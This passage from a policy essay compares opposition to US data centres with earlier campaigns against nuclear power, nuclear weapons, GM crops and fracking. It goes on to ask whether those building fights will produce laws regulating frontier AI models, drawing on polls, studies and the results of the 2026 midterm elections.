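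A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 85% of the time produces about 7.4 terawatt-hours a year. At those death rates, replacing it with coal would cause about 210 deaths a year, and replacing it with gas would cause about 21. The true rates could be four times higher or lower. The reason for a cancellation affects its death toll as well as who deserves the blame, because cancelling a reactor whose power nobody needed causes no such deaths.

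Kharecha and Hansen assumed that coal would have replaced about 95% of nuclear power, which makes their total large. Coal plants resembled reactors in size and running hours, so the assumption is reasonable for those decades, though less so for the future. When Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues criticised the paper, Kharecha and Hansen (2013), in *Response to comment on "Prevented mortality and greenhouse gas emissions"*, denied presuming that nuclear power was the only major alternative to fossil fuels. Their estimate also leaves out the danger that civilian nuclear programmes help countries build weapons, which they thought nobody could meaningfully quantify.

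### Germany's phase-out

Protest influenced the outcome much more in Germany. Campaigners had fought reactors since the 1970s, and their movement grew after fallout from Chernobyl reached the country in 1986. A government that included the Green Party agreed to close every reactor by 2022. Angela Merkel's government then extended the deadline into the 2030s, but the Fukushima accident in March 2011 led an estimated 250,000 people to protest. Within months Merkel had closed eight reactors and restored the 2022 date.

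The accident also mattered, but people in France and Britain saw the same news and their governments kept their reactors. Four decades of campaigning had prepared Germany to react differently. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) add in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* that no change in the economics of German reactors explains the decision.

They studied the ten reactors that closed between 2011 and 2017. They trained a model on hourly data for demand, weather, fuel prices and output to predict what each power plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. The closures removed about 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear power a year. Hard coal plants produced 28.5 terawatt-hours more than they otherwise would have, and gas plants 8.3 more. Net imports made up another 10.2.

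Total German coal output hardly changed over those years, so a simple chart would not show the effect of closing the reactors. Wind and solar power were growing fast and could have replaced coal if the reactors had stayed open, but much of the new clean power in effect replaced nuclear power instead.

Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the extra pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year. Their second method, based on air monitors near power plants, put the cost of those deaths at about $4.3 billion a year instead of $8.7 billion. At the $7.9 million they assigned to each life, that implies about 540 deaths a year, though this method counted only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a later preprint, estimated 5,800 avoidable deaths in total, fewer than the 7,700 implied by seven years at 1,100 a year.

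The researchers first estimated the full cost of the phase-out to society at $12 billion a year. The peer-reviewed version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, 2022), reduced this to between €3 billion and €8 billion. Even so, policymakers would have had to greatly overestimate the danger or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile.

The closures may also have led Germany to build more renewable power, though this benefit is hard to measure. After deciding on the closures, Germany raised its 2020 target for renewable electricity from 30% to 35%, a difference of about 30 terawatt-hours a year. If the phase-out caused all of that increase, new renewable power made up for over half of the lost nuclear output. Jarvis and colleagues regard 30 terawatt-hours as an upper limit.

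The phase-out added little to Germany's dependence on Russian gas during the years in the study, although people often blame it for that dependence, which became a serious weakness after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Generating the extra 8.3 terawatt-hours would have taken about 2% of the gas the country used. But closing reactors did leave Germany with fewer alternatives in the crisis, and the government brought coal plants back into service and kept the last three reactors open until April 2023.

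The policy stayed popular, with 81% of Germans in favour in a 2015 survey. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that people overestimate the danger of nuclear accidents and notice air pollution less. Deaths from the extra coal are harder to notice than a reactor accident because nobody can identify the particular people who died from it.

### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign called on the United States and the Soviet Union to simultaneously stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, drafted its founding document in late 1979. Earlier peace groups had asked only the United States to stop, and Forsberg thought most Americans would support a freeze that also bound the Soviets.

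Nearly a million people rallied in New York on 12 June 1982, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. That autumn a nuclear freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, and it won in nine of the states and all but three of the local votes. About 18 million people voted on it and 60% were in favour, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a campaign group. Nearly 70 times as many people voted on the freeze as voted on local data centre measures in November 2026.

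President Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped to start the campaign, but the FBI found no evidence that the Soviets directed it. In private, his staff took the campaign seriously. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* quotes a White House memo from April 1982 in which an aide concluded that it would be "exceedingly difficult" to neutralise the movement completely. Another aide recommended adopting the campaign's language to win over some of its supporters.

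In 1983 the House of Representatives passed a nuclear freeze resolution, but the Senate defeated one. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform. Reagan won re-election easily and never negotiated a freeze. News coverage dropped off and the movement faded.

Historians still disagree about whether the 1980s campaign against nuclear weapons changed anything. Wittner thinks it did, because Reagan began to say that a nuclear war could never be won, then looked for a Soviet leader to negotiate with. Mikhail Gorbachev met Western peace campaigners and took up several of their ideas. By the early 1990s both countries had stopped testing and had begun to cut their arsenals. Freeman, in *Dreams for a Decade*, also gives activists a large role, arguing that they helped move both governments from limiting weapons to reducing them.

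Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, objects that the arms build-up continued despite the nuclear freeze movement, which had lost its strength before the 1984 election. Peterson links the movement's rise partly to the recession, when Americans resented paying for missiles while social programmes shrank. Griffith (2025), in a review of *Dreams for a Decade*, points out that Reagan did the opposite of what the movement demanded. He sent hundreds of new missiles to Europe, then traded them away in the 1987 treaty that eliminated a class of medium-range missiles on both sides. If Griffith is right, an early victory for the protesters might have left Reagan without the missiles that made the treaty possible.

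The treaty's central idea was Reagan's "zero option", under which neither side would keep such missiles. Richard Burt of the State Department told an activist in 1981 that officials had taken the idea from protesters' banners, according to History News Network. They adopted it to weaken the protests, and many observers at the time thought the Soviets would never accept it. So protesters may have supplied the proposal without persuading the officials who made it. The credit would belong mainly to European protesters, because Reagan announced the zero option seven months before the New York rally.

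The protests seem most likely to have had some influence on arms control without forcing Reagan into it. According to the review *Nuclear Freeze in a Cold War* (2018), the historian William Knoblauch doesn't think protesters forced him, but he also doesn't call them ineffective just because they missed many of their goals. The danger of nuclear war fell in the late 1980s, but nobody can say how much it would have fallen with Gorbachev in power and no protests in the West.

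### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The European Union stopped approving new GM crops in 1998. Approvals resumed in 2004, but European farmers still grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize planted mostly in Spain. In 2015 the EU let its members ban GM crops it had approved, and more than half did.

Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and other groups were largely responsible for this. They lobbied governments, tore up field trials and pressed supermarkets to drop GM ingredients. The timing also helped them, because Europeans had just learned from mad cow disease that officials could be wrong about food safety.

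Europe still uses GM crops, but the growing moved abroad. Its farmers import around 30 million tonnes of soya products a year to feed animals, mostly GM varieties from the Americas. Research moved too. In 2012 the German company BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant science business to North Carolina.

Europe's campaign against GM crops appears to have reduced few risks. A 2016 review by the US National Academies found no sign that GM foods were more dangerous to eat than other foods. Europe did avoid some of the herbicide-resistant weeds that spread in American fields. However, a meta-analysis of 147 studies worldwide found that GM crops had cut pesticide use by 37% and raised yields by 22% on average (Klümper and Qaim, 2014). The gains were larger in poor countries, so European farmers probably missed out on less than these averages suggest.

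European opposition to GM crops may also have harmed people outside Europe. In 2002 Zambia refused GM maize as food aid during a severe food shortage, partly because it feared for its exports to Europe. When a large market rejects a technology, that can influence countries that took no part in the original debate.

### New York's fracking ban

Fracking releases gas by pumping water, sand and chemicals into rock at high pressure. The Marcellus Shale, a huge gas-bearing formation, lies under both Pennsylvania and southern New York. Pennsylvania let companies drill, but New York withheld permits from 2008 while it studied the effects, and Governor Andrew Cuomo announced a ban in December 2014.

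The campaign began much as data centre fights do, with residents going to town boards. Well over a hundred towns adopted bans or pauses. Drillers sued, and in June 2014 the state's highest court ruled that towns could use zoning to keep them out. Cuomo imposed his ban six months later, based on a health review that found too much uncertainty about the risks. Low gas prices had also made drilling less attractive, so he gave up less by banning it than he would have a few years earlier.

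In Texas, the state sided against the campaigners. Voters in the city of Denton banned fracking in November 2014. Six months later, Governor Greg Abbott, who would pause data centres in 2026, signed a law that stopped Texas cities from passing such bans.

Pennsylvania's gas output rose from about 0.2 trillion cubic feet in 2008 to more than 7 trillion in 2021. New York's fracking ban caused little of that increase, since companies preferred the thicker shale to the south and had started drilling there before the ban. New Yorkers kept burning gas. The state already bought nearly all its gas from elsewhere before the ban, which weakens R Street's argument that the ban made it more dependent on its neighbours.

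New York's fracking ban probably benefited people living where the wells would have been drilled. A 2017 study by Currie, Greenstone and Meckel of more than a million births in Pennsylvania found that babies born within a kilometre of a fracking well were 25% more likely to have a low birth weight. The effect faded within a few kilometres, so the ban could prevent this harm in New York even though gas production grew elsewhere. The ban did much less for the climate, because gas produced in other states causes just as much warming.

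### How the danger adds up

A reactor threatens mainly the region around it. If a country closes one of its ten similar reactors, it removes about a tenth of its accident risk, and the people nearby gain most of the benefit. In symbols, with r for the risk from each reactor:

total accident risk ≈ r<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>2</sub> + … + r<sub>n</sub>

Carbon dioxide adds up in a similar way, but its harm is global, so avoiding a tonne of emissions anywhere helps a little.

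Catastrophic AI risk depends much more on the most dangerous system anywhere. If d is how dangerous each developer's best system is, then roughly:

catastrophic AI risk depends on the largest of d<sub>1</sub>, d<sub>2</sub>, …, d<sub>n</sub>

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described a similar problem in 1983. He imagined an island where each family builds the sea wall on its own land. The sea comes in where the wall is lowest, so a family with a high wall can still drown because a neighbour built carelessly.

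A county that refuses a data centre is in much the same position as that family. It can keep turbines and noise away, but it can't protect itself from a model trained in another state or country. If the refusal slows a developer that is behind the leaders, the most dangerous system may be built just as soon. Refusing a site reduces catastrophic risk only if it slows the leaders or helps win rules that cover everyone.

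The formula is a simplification. If several companies have equally dangerous systems, each adds another chance of an accident or theft, so stopping one of them would reduce the risk somewhat. But the people who refuse a site would still get only a tiny share of the protection, whereas a town that keeps out a reactor gets most of the benefit.

### Where the comparisons break

The campaign against fracking most closely resembles the opposition to data centres. In both cases, residents worried about water and air, used zoning to oppose projects, and then won a pause from the state. Companies carried on across the state border, and people in the state kept using the product.

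The comparison fails in one important way, because New York's gas stays underground for as long as the ban lasts, whereas a developer who loses a site can install the same chips somewhere else. But gas companies in 2014 had plenty of cheap gas to drill elsewhere, while AI companies are short of sites with power. Losing a good site may therefore hurt an AI company more than losing New York hurt the drillers.

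Nuclear power is a weaker comparison than it seems. Closing a reactor takes electricity off the grid, and in Germany coal replaced that electricity and people died as a result. Blocking a data centre creates no shortfall, because the centre would have used electricity. Harm like Germany's is more likely where opponents stop a power line and the developer burns gas near people's homes instead. The Shoreham nuclear plant is a better comparison, because local officials defeated that very expensive project by refusing to cooperate.

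Europe's experience with GM crops suggests that a country which bans data centres but keeps using AI would import the service, as Europe imports soya, and might lose researchers and some of its influence over how companies develop the technology. But European campaigners could also succeed through supermarkets, where shoppers could read a label and refuse GM food, whereas chatbot users can't tell which data centre produced an answer.

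The nuclear freeze movement is the closest match for the protests against AI companies. Both movements feared a catastrophe that no town could keep out and wanted rivals to stop together. The freeze has little in common with zoning fights over data centres. Many towns voted for it without any legal power over missiles, whereas towns that vote on data centres do have power over the buildings, though most of their voters are not thinking about extinction.

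An agreement on AI would be harder to reach than a nuclear freeze. Two governments owned over 95% of the world's nuclear warheads and could count most of each other's large nuclear missiles by satellite. Several private companies build frontier AI models and expect to make a great deal of money from them, and algorithms are much harder to monitor than missiles.

Nuclear weapons also need rare materials, which has helped governments limit their spread. Nat Purser argues in Asterisk that data centres have no equivalent, because land, power, cooling and fibre-optic cable are available in so many places. She makes a partial exception for the most advanced chips, but county boards can't restrict who buys those, as national governments can.

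## Whether building fights lead to rules for AI

County boards can't decide how companies train AI models, so residents who want a say in that need Congress or a state legislature to act. One prediction is that fights over data centres will give legislators a reason to regulate AI and voters who will reward them for it. Masley predicts instead that politicians will be able to ban a data centre, claim to have dealt with AI, and then neglect to regulate the models.

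Rules for buildings cover things like power, water, noise and secrecy. Rules for models cover what a developer must do before or after releasing a powerful system, such as testing it for dangerous abilities or reporting accidents. If the first prediction is right, politicians who act on buildings should later act on models too. If Masley is right, laws on buildings should pass while laws on models stall.

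### What the opposition has won

The main concessions from companies and governments so far are terms for buildings:

| Concession | Main terms | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Act | State regulators consider making data centres above 100 megawatts pay for grid upgrades | Passed the House, blocked in the Senate |
| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | The federal energy regulator protects other customers from data centres' costs | Before the Senate |
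| Pennsylvania's GRID Standards | Faster permits and tax incentives for developers that meet the state's terms | Voluntary |
| Microsoft's community plan | The company covers its power costs and stops seeking local property tax cuts | Company promise |
| OpenAI's framework | New commitments to communities where it builds | Company promise |

The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3 in September 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The bill would require state regulators to consider charging data centres the full cost of the upgrades they need, but regulators could decide against it. Critics called the bill largely symbolic, according to American Journal News.

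Pennsylvania's terms are more demanding but optional. Depp writes that they cover clean power, labour and community benefits, and that a developer can refuse them all and still build under ordinary rules. The state House voted 134–68 to write the standards into law, but the Senate didn't act.

Microsoft announced its plan in January 2026. OpenAI published its framework two days after the November elections and asked lawmakers for "clear rules for how the industry builds", according to KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*. The request does not cover what OpenAI trains in the buildings. President Trump has also called for cash payments to communities that accept data centres.

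These concessions could reduce local harm or make companies pay for more of it. But they would leave catastrophic AI risk almost unchanged, because a developer could meet every term and still train the same model.

### Where the model laws came from

California and New York both have laws on frontier models. California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, has similar requirements that begin in January 2027.

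Data centre opponents probably had little to do with either law. Both governors signed before opposition surged in 2026, and voters were still evenly split on data centres in Heatmap's first poll in 2025. Encode and the Secure AI Project, two groups that work on AI policy, were among the official sponsors of California's bill. Its author, the state senator Scott Wiener, presented it as a way to reduce catastrophic risk. The law even set up a group to plan a public computing cluster, which would need a data centre. Supporters of the RAISE Act also argued that it would help prevent catastrophes, such as someone using AI to make a biological weapon.

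Some laws on how people use AI are older still. In 2024 Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems, and Illinois passed one against discriminatory AI in hiring, which took effect in January 2026. Legislators didn't need a fight over a building to start regulating AI. But laws from 2024 and 2025 can't show what the much larger opposition of 2026 will lead to.

Some opponents of data centres want rules for both construction and AI. The AI Now Institute tells data centre campaigners that the two go "hand in hand", and in its guide it asks states to make AI companies accept independent testing from data collection to deployment. The guide shows that the demands are compatible, but not that people who come to a hearing about water will later campaign for model testing.

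### The crowding-out argument

Masley thinks voters would now see a candidate who wants to ban data centres as tougher on AI than one who wants heavy regulation of AI companies to prevent a catastrophe. He argues that once politicians have taken credit for a moratorium, a second AI bill that sets rules for models may seem unnecessary. He says he really isn't sure about this, and that the public could get both.

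Events in Congress in September gave him some support. St. George (2026), in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*, reported that members were debating AI regulation, with no vote expected soon, while the House prepared to vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill to shield residents from data centre costs. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, called the bill "fakery" meant to make voters forget that Republicans had tried to stop states from regulating AI.

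That is close to what Masley fears, although the bill was about costs and wasn't a moratorium. It is still weak evidence of crowding out, because Congress hadn't passed a general law on frontier models even when few people cared about data centres. The Senate's response also suggests a limit to the tactic, because politicians have good reason to stop their rivals from taking credit for a symbolic law. Democrats blocked the bill five weeks before the election. According to *Dems deny GOP a midterm win by blocking Husted data center bill* (Sivak and Merino, 2026), this denied Republicans a victory to campaign on.

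In New York, the same governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, which sets rules for AI models, and paused permits for large data centres seven months later. Because the act came first, the pause can't have prevented it. States that pause data centres before they have any rules for models will be a better test of whether pauses make such rules less likely.

Experiments on climate policy suggest that crowding out can happen. *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) reports six experiments in which participants who were offered an easy measure, enrolling households in green energy by default, were less willing to support a carbon tax, which would do more but cost people money. The effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the easy measure would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. By analogy, campaigners could reduce the danger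 Masley describes by saying plainly that a county ban doesn't make any model safer. But voters may react differently, because a ban on data centres is a much bigger step than a change of default.

Data centre bills could also leave legislators with too little time for rules on AI models. Representative Greg Landsman plans to combine his proposals on electricity costs, water, secrecy and farmland into a "mega data center bill" (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*). Representative Nanette Barragán wants annual reports on the environmental effects of every AI data centre above 50 megawatts. Both sit on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which also has a strong claim to handle any bill on AI.

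A special committee on AI could draw more attention to rules for AI models. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, note that Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, hasn't ruled one out, but that some incoming committee leaders oppose it to protect their own jurisdiction. If Congress neglects rules for AI models in 2027, this kind of dispute may be a better explanation than the data centre bills.

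### What the November winners propose

Most of the governors who won in November want tighter rules for data centres. Data Center Watch looked at 34 winners and found that 32 supported stronger regulation and 12 supported bans or moratoriums, according to KSL. Their best-known proposals concern buildings:

- Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia and Hannah Pingree in Maine have called for statewide pauses.
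- Amy Acton in Ohio has promised to block projects that don't meet certain standards.
- David Crowley in Wisconsin is considering rules on water and energy disclosure, and on community support before a project can go ahead.

Governors have more power over buildings than over models, so these proposals don't show that they would oppose a model law.

Members of Congress have more say over AI models, and some election winners link models to data centres. William Lawrence of Michigan built his House campaign on opposition to local data centres and also called for a pause in AI development, according to Crowell &amp; Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). He is the clearest example of the first prediction. Other campaigns focused more on the data centres themselves. James Talarico, the new senator from Texas, wants to end a state tax break for data centres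 that could cost nearly $3.3 billion. Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, supports a local moratorium in Ypsilanti Township and federal regulation of the data centre industry, according to Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026).

Wiener also won a House seat, as did Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's law. Both were known for regulating AI itself, and both had help from Public First, a political funding network that shares its name with a polling company. The network's donors include Dario Amodei and other supporters of AI safety, and it spent more than $63 million on the elections, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

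Ten of the 17 congressional candidates that Public First backed won. Leading the Future, a rival network that wants lighter regulation, backed 48 and at least 41 won, but many of them were in safe seats, so we can learn little from comparing the two success rates. The side that spent more didn't always win. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, lost a House primary in June although Public First spent $15 million to help him and Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him.

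Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to pass a strong law on AI models in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful ones. That would be stronger than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. He reasons that Democrats will need only four Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and that members of Congress now fear the AI industry's election spending less. President Trump would still have to sign the bill, and Hashim accepts that this is not certain.

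### How much credit data centres could claim

If Congress does pass such a law, the fights over data centres would deserve some credit only if they helped to elect its supporters or changed legislators' minds. The polls give very different impressions of how much the issue mattered:

| Poll | What voters said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" | 56% |
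| AP Voter Poll | AI data centres were "crucial" to their vote | About 25% |
| Cygnal | AI drove their vote | 1% |
| New York Times/Siena | AI or data centres were their most important issue | Under 0.5% |

The results probably differ mostly because the questions were different. Voters can call several issues crucial but can name only one as the most important. Mills (2026) reports the Cygnal result in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report the Siena result in *Was this the AI election?*. Together, the polls suggest that data centres mattered a little to a lot of people and decided few votes on their own.

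The campaigns treated data centres as an issue that could win votes, spending more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned them. Democrats outspent Republicans by over three to one. ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli article based on a Politico investigation, counts 659 Democratic advertisements that mentioned data centres, compared with none between 2020 and 2024. It credits supporters of AI safety with turning an abstract fear of extinction into everyday issues such as jobs, children's safety and data centres. This is the most direct link so far between AI safety and opposition to data centres, because people who wanted rules for AI models used anger about data centres to help elect their allies.

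Some Democratic strategists want to make that link permanent. After the elections, the Guardrails Alliance, a Democratic-aligned super PAC, sent Democratic offices in Congress a guide to turning anxiety about data centres into support for AI rules. In *How to Channel Voters’ Anxieties About Data Centers*, the alliance's representative, Shaunna Thomas, told Holzman that people in its polls and focus groups objected most to data centres built specifically for AI. She also said the public sees slowing construction as a way to slow AI.

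Thomas's group has an interest in that conclusion, and in Change Research's poll, leaving AI out of the question made little difference. Mills reports that Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told a webinar that voters felt the world was slipping out of their control and weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing. If he is right, voters might reward a politician for either a model law or a moratorium, and politicians would be tempted to choose the easier one.

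Republicans may have concluded only that data centres hurt candidates. Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) reports that a memo from their Senate campaign committee called data centres "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". The memo warned that if he lost, politicians elsewhere would stay away from the next data centre. A senator could do that and still vote against every rule for AI models.

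### Research on the effects of protest

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments that tested whether radical protesters help or hurt moderate groups in the same movement. The experiments had 2,772 participants in total, and one was about animal rights and the other about climate change. Everyone read the same description of a moderate group, but what they read about another group in the movement varied. People supported the moderates more when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

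*Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson, Rogers and Ozden, 2024) reports a similar result outside the laboratory. The researchers surveyed about 1,400 people before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London for a week in November 2022. Support for the more moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and tended to rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. But the study had no comparison group that missed the protests, and a United Nations climate summit was in the news that week.

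Radical tactics usually hurt the group that uses them. In six experiments reported in *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020), people who read about protesters doing things like blocking a motorway or vandalising property supported the protesters' movement less than people who read about milder protests. In five of the six, they also became less supportive of the cause itself. So a radical group might make a moderate group look better while making some people care less about what both groups want.

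These results apply best to the small groups that protest against AI companies. Stop AI's blockades might make PauseAI look more reasonable, if people can tell the two groups apart. The results apply much less to the fights over data centres, where most opponents use ordinary methods such as speaking at hearings and voting.

The experiments offer some evidence against the hope that a national moratorium bill will make rules for models seem moderate. Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill makes a radical demand through an ordinary political tactic, and radical demands alone didn't help moderates in the experiments. But legislators may react differently because they bargain. A company that fears a moratorium might accept mandatory testing to avoid it.

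The best evidence that protest can change laws comes from the Tea Party, a conservative movement that held rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag, Veuger and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2013) compared places where it rained that day with similar places where it didn't. Dry places had bigger rallies, and Republicans won more votes there in 2010. Members of Congress also voted more conservatively if their districts had large protests. Since rain falls by chance, the results can't easily be explained by protesters gathering where people were already conservative.

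This study supports part of the first prediction, because it suggests that a big local protest can change how a legislator votes. But those legislators moved in the direction the protesters wanted, so a large protest over a data centre's water use should lead to stricter water rules rather than a law on AI models, which would take further campaigning.

### Whether opposition is becoming partisan

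Voters in both parties dislike nearby data centres. The AP Voter Poll found majorities against a local data centre in both Republican and Democratic states, though support was higher in some Republican states such as Wyoming and West Virginia. In July, 74% of Pennsylvania voters opposed one nearby, and Republicans, Democrats and independents agreed. Conserve Ohio, which helped ten cities and villages restrict very large data centres in November, describes itself as bipartisan.

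Politicians also agree across party lines when the question is who pays. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the Ratepayer Protection Act 52–0 in July, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026). In November the Senate voted 73–25 to take up the American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Republican Shelley Moore Capito helped introduce. Even the vote on Pennsylvania's standards crossed party lines. Democrats had only a one-seat majority in the state House, so about 30 Republicans must have joined them.

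The agreement does not extend to stopping construction. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee, firmly opposes a pause, according to Patteson and Merino (2026) in *Daily on Energy*. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, has called for a national one. A few Republicans disagree with Guthrie. Brookings reports that Representative Nancy Mace has supported a moratorium in her state, South Carolina.

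Elections can also push both parties to oppose data centres. Crowley, the Wisconsin Democrat, opposed a moratorium but then supported one after his Republican opponent attacked him over data centres. A pro-Trump super PAC has also criticised Democrats for their links to data centres. Republicans who lost seats in November could compete for voters who oppose data centres instead of defending the industry.

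Partisanship would matter less for a town's zoning than for a law on AI models. A Democratic state can pause construction without any Republican votes, but a federal law on models will need some, and probably Trump's signature. Some Republicans, such as Obernolte, already support rules for models, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. That support could shrink if Republicans come to see these rules as part of a Democratic campaign against data centres. Keeping the two subjects in separate bills would give them less reason to see the rules that way.
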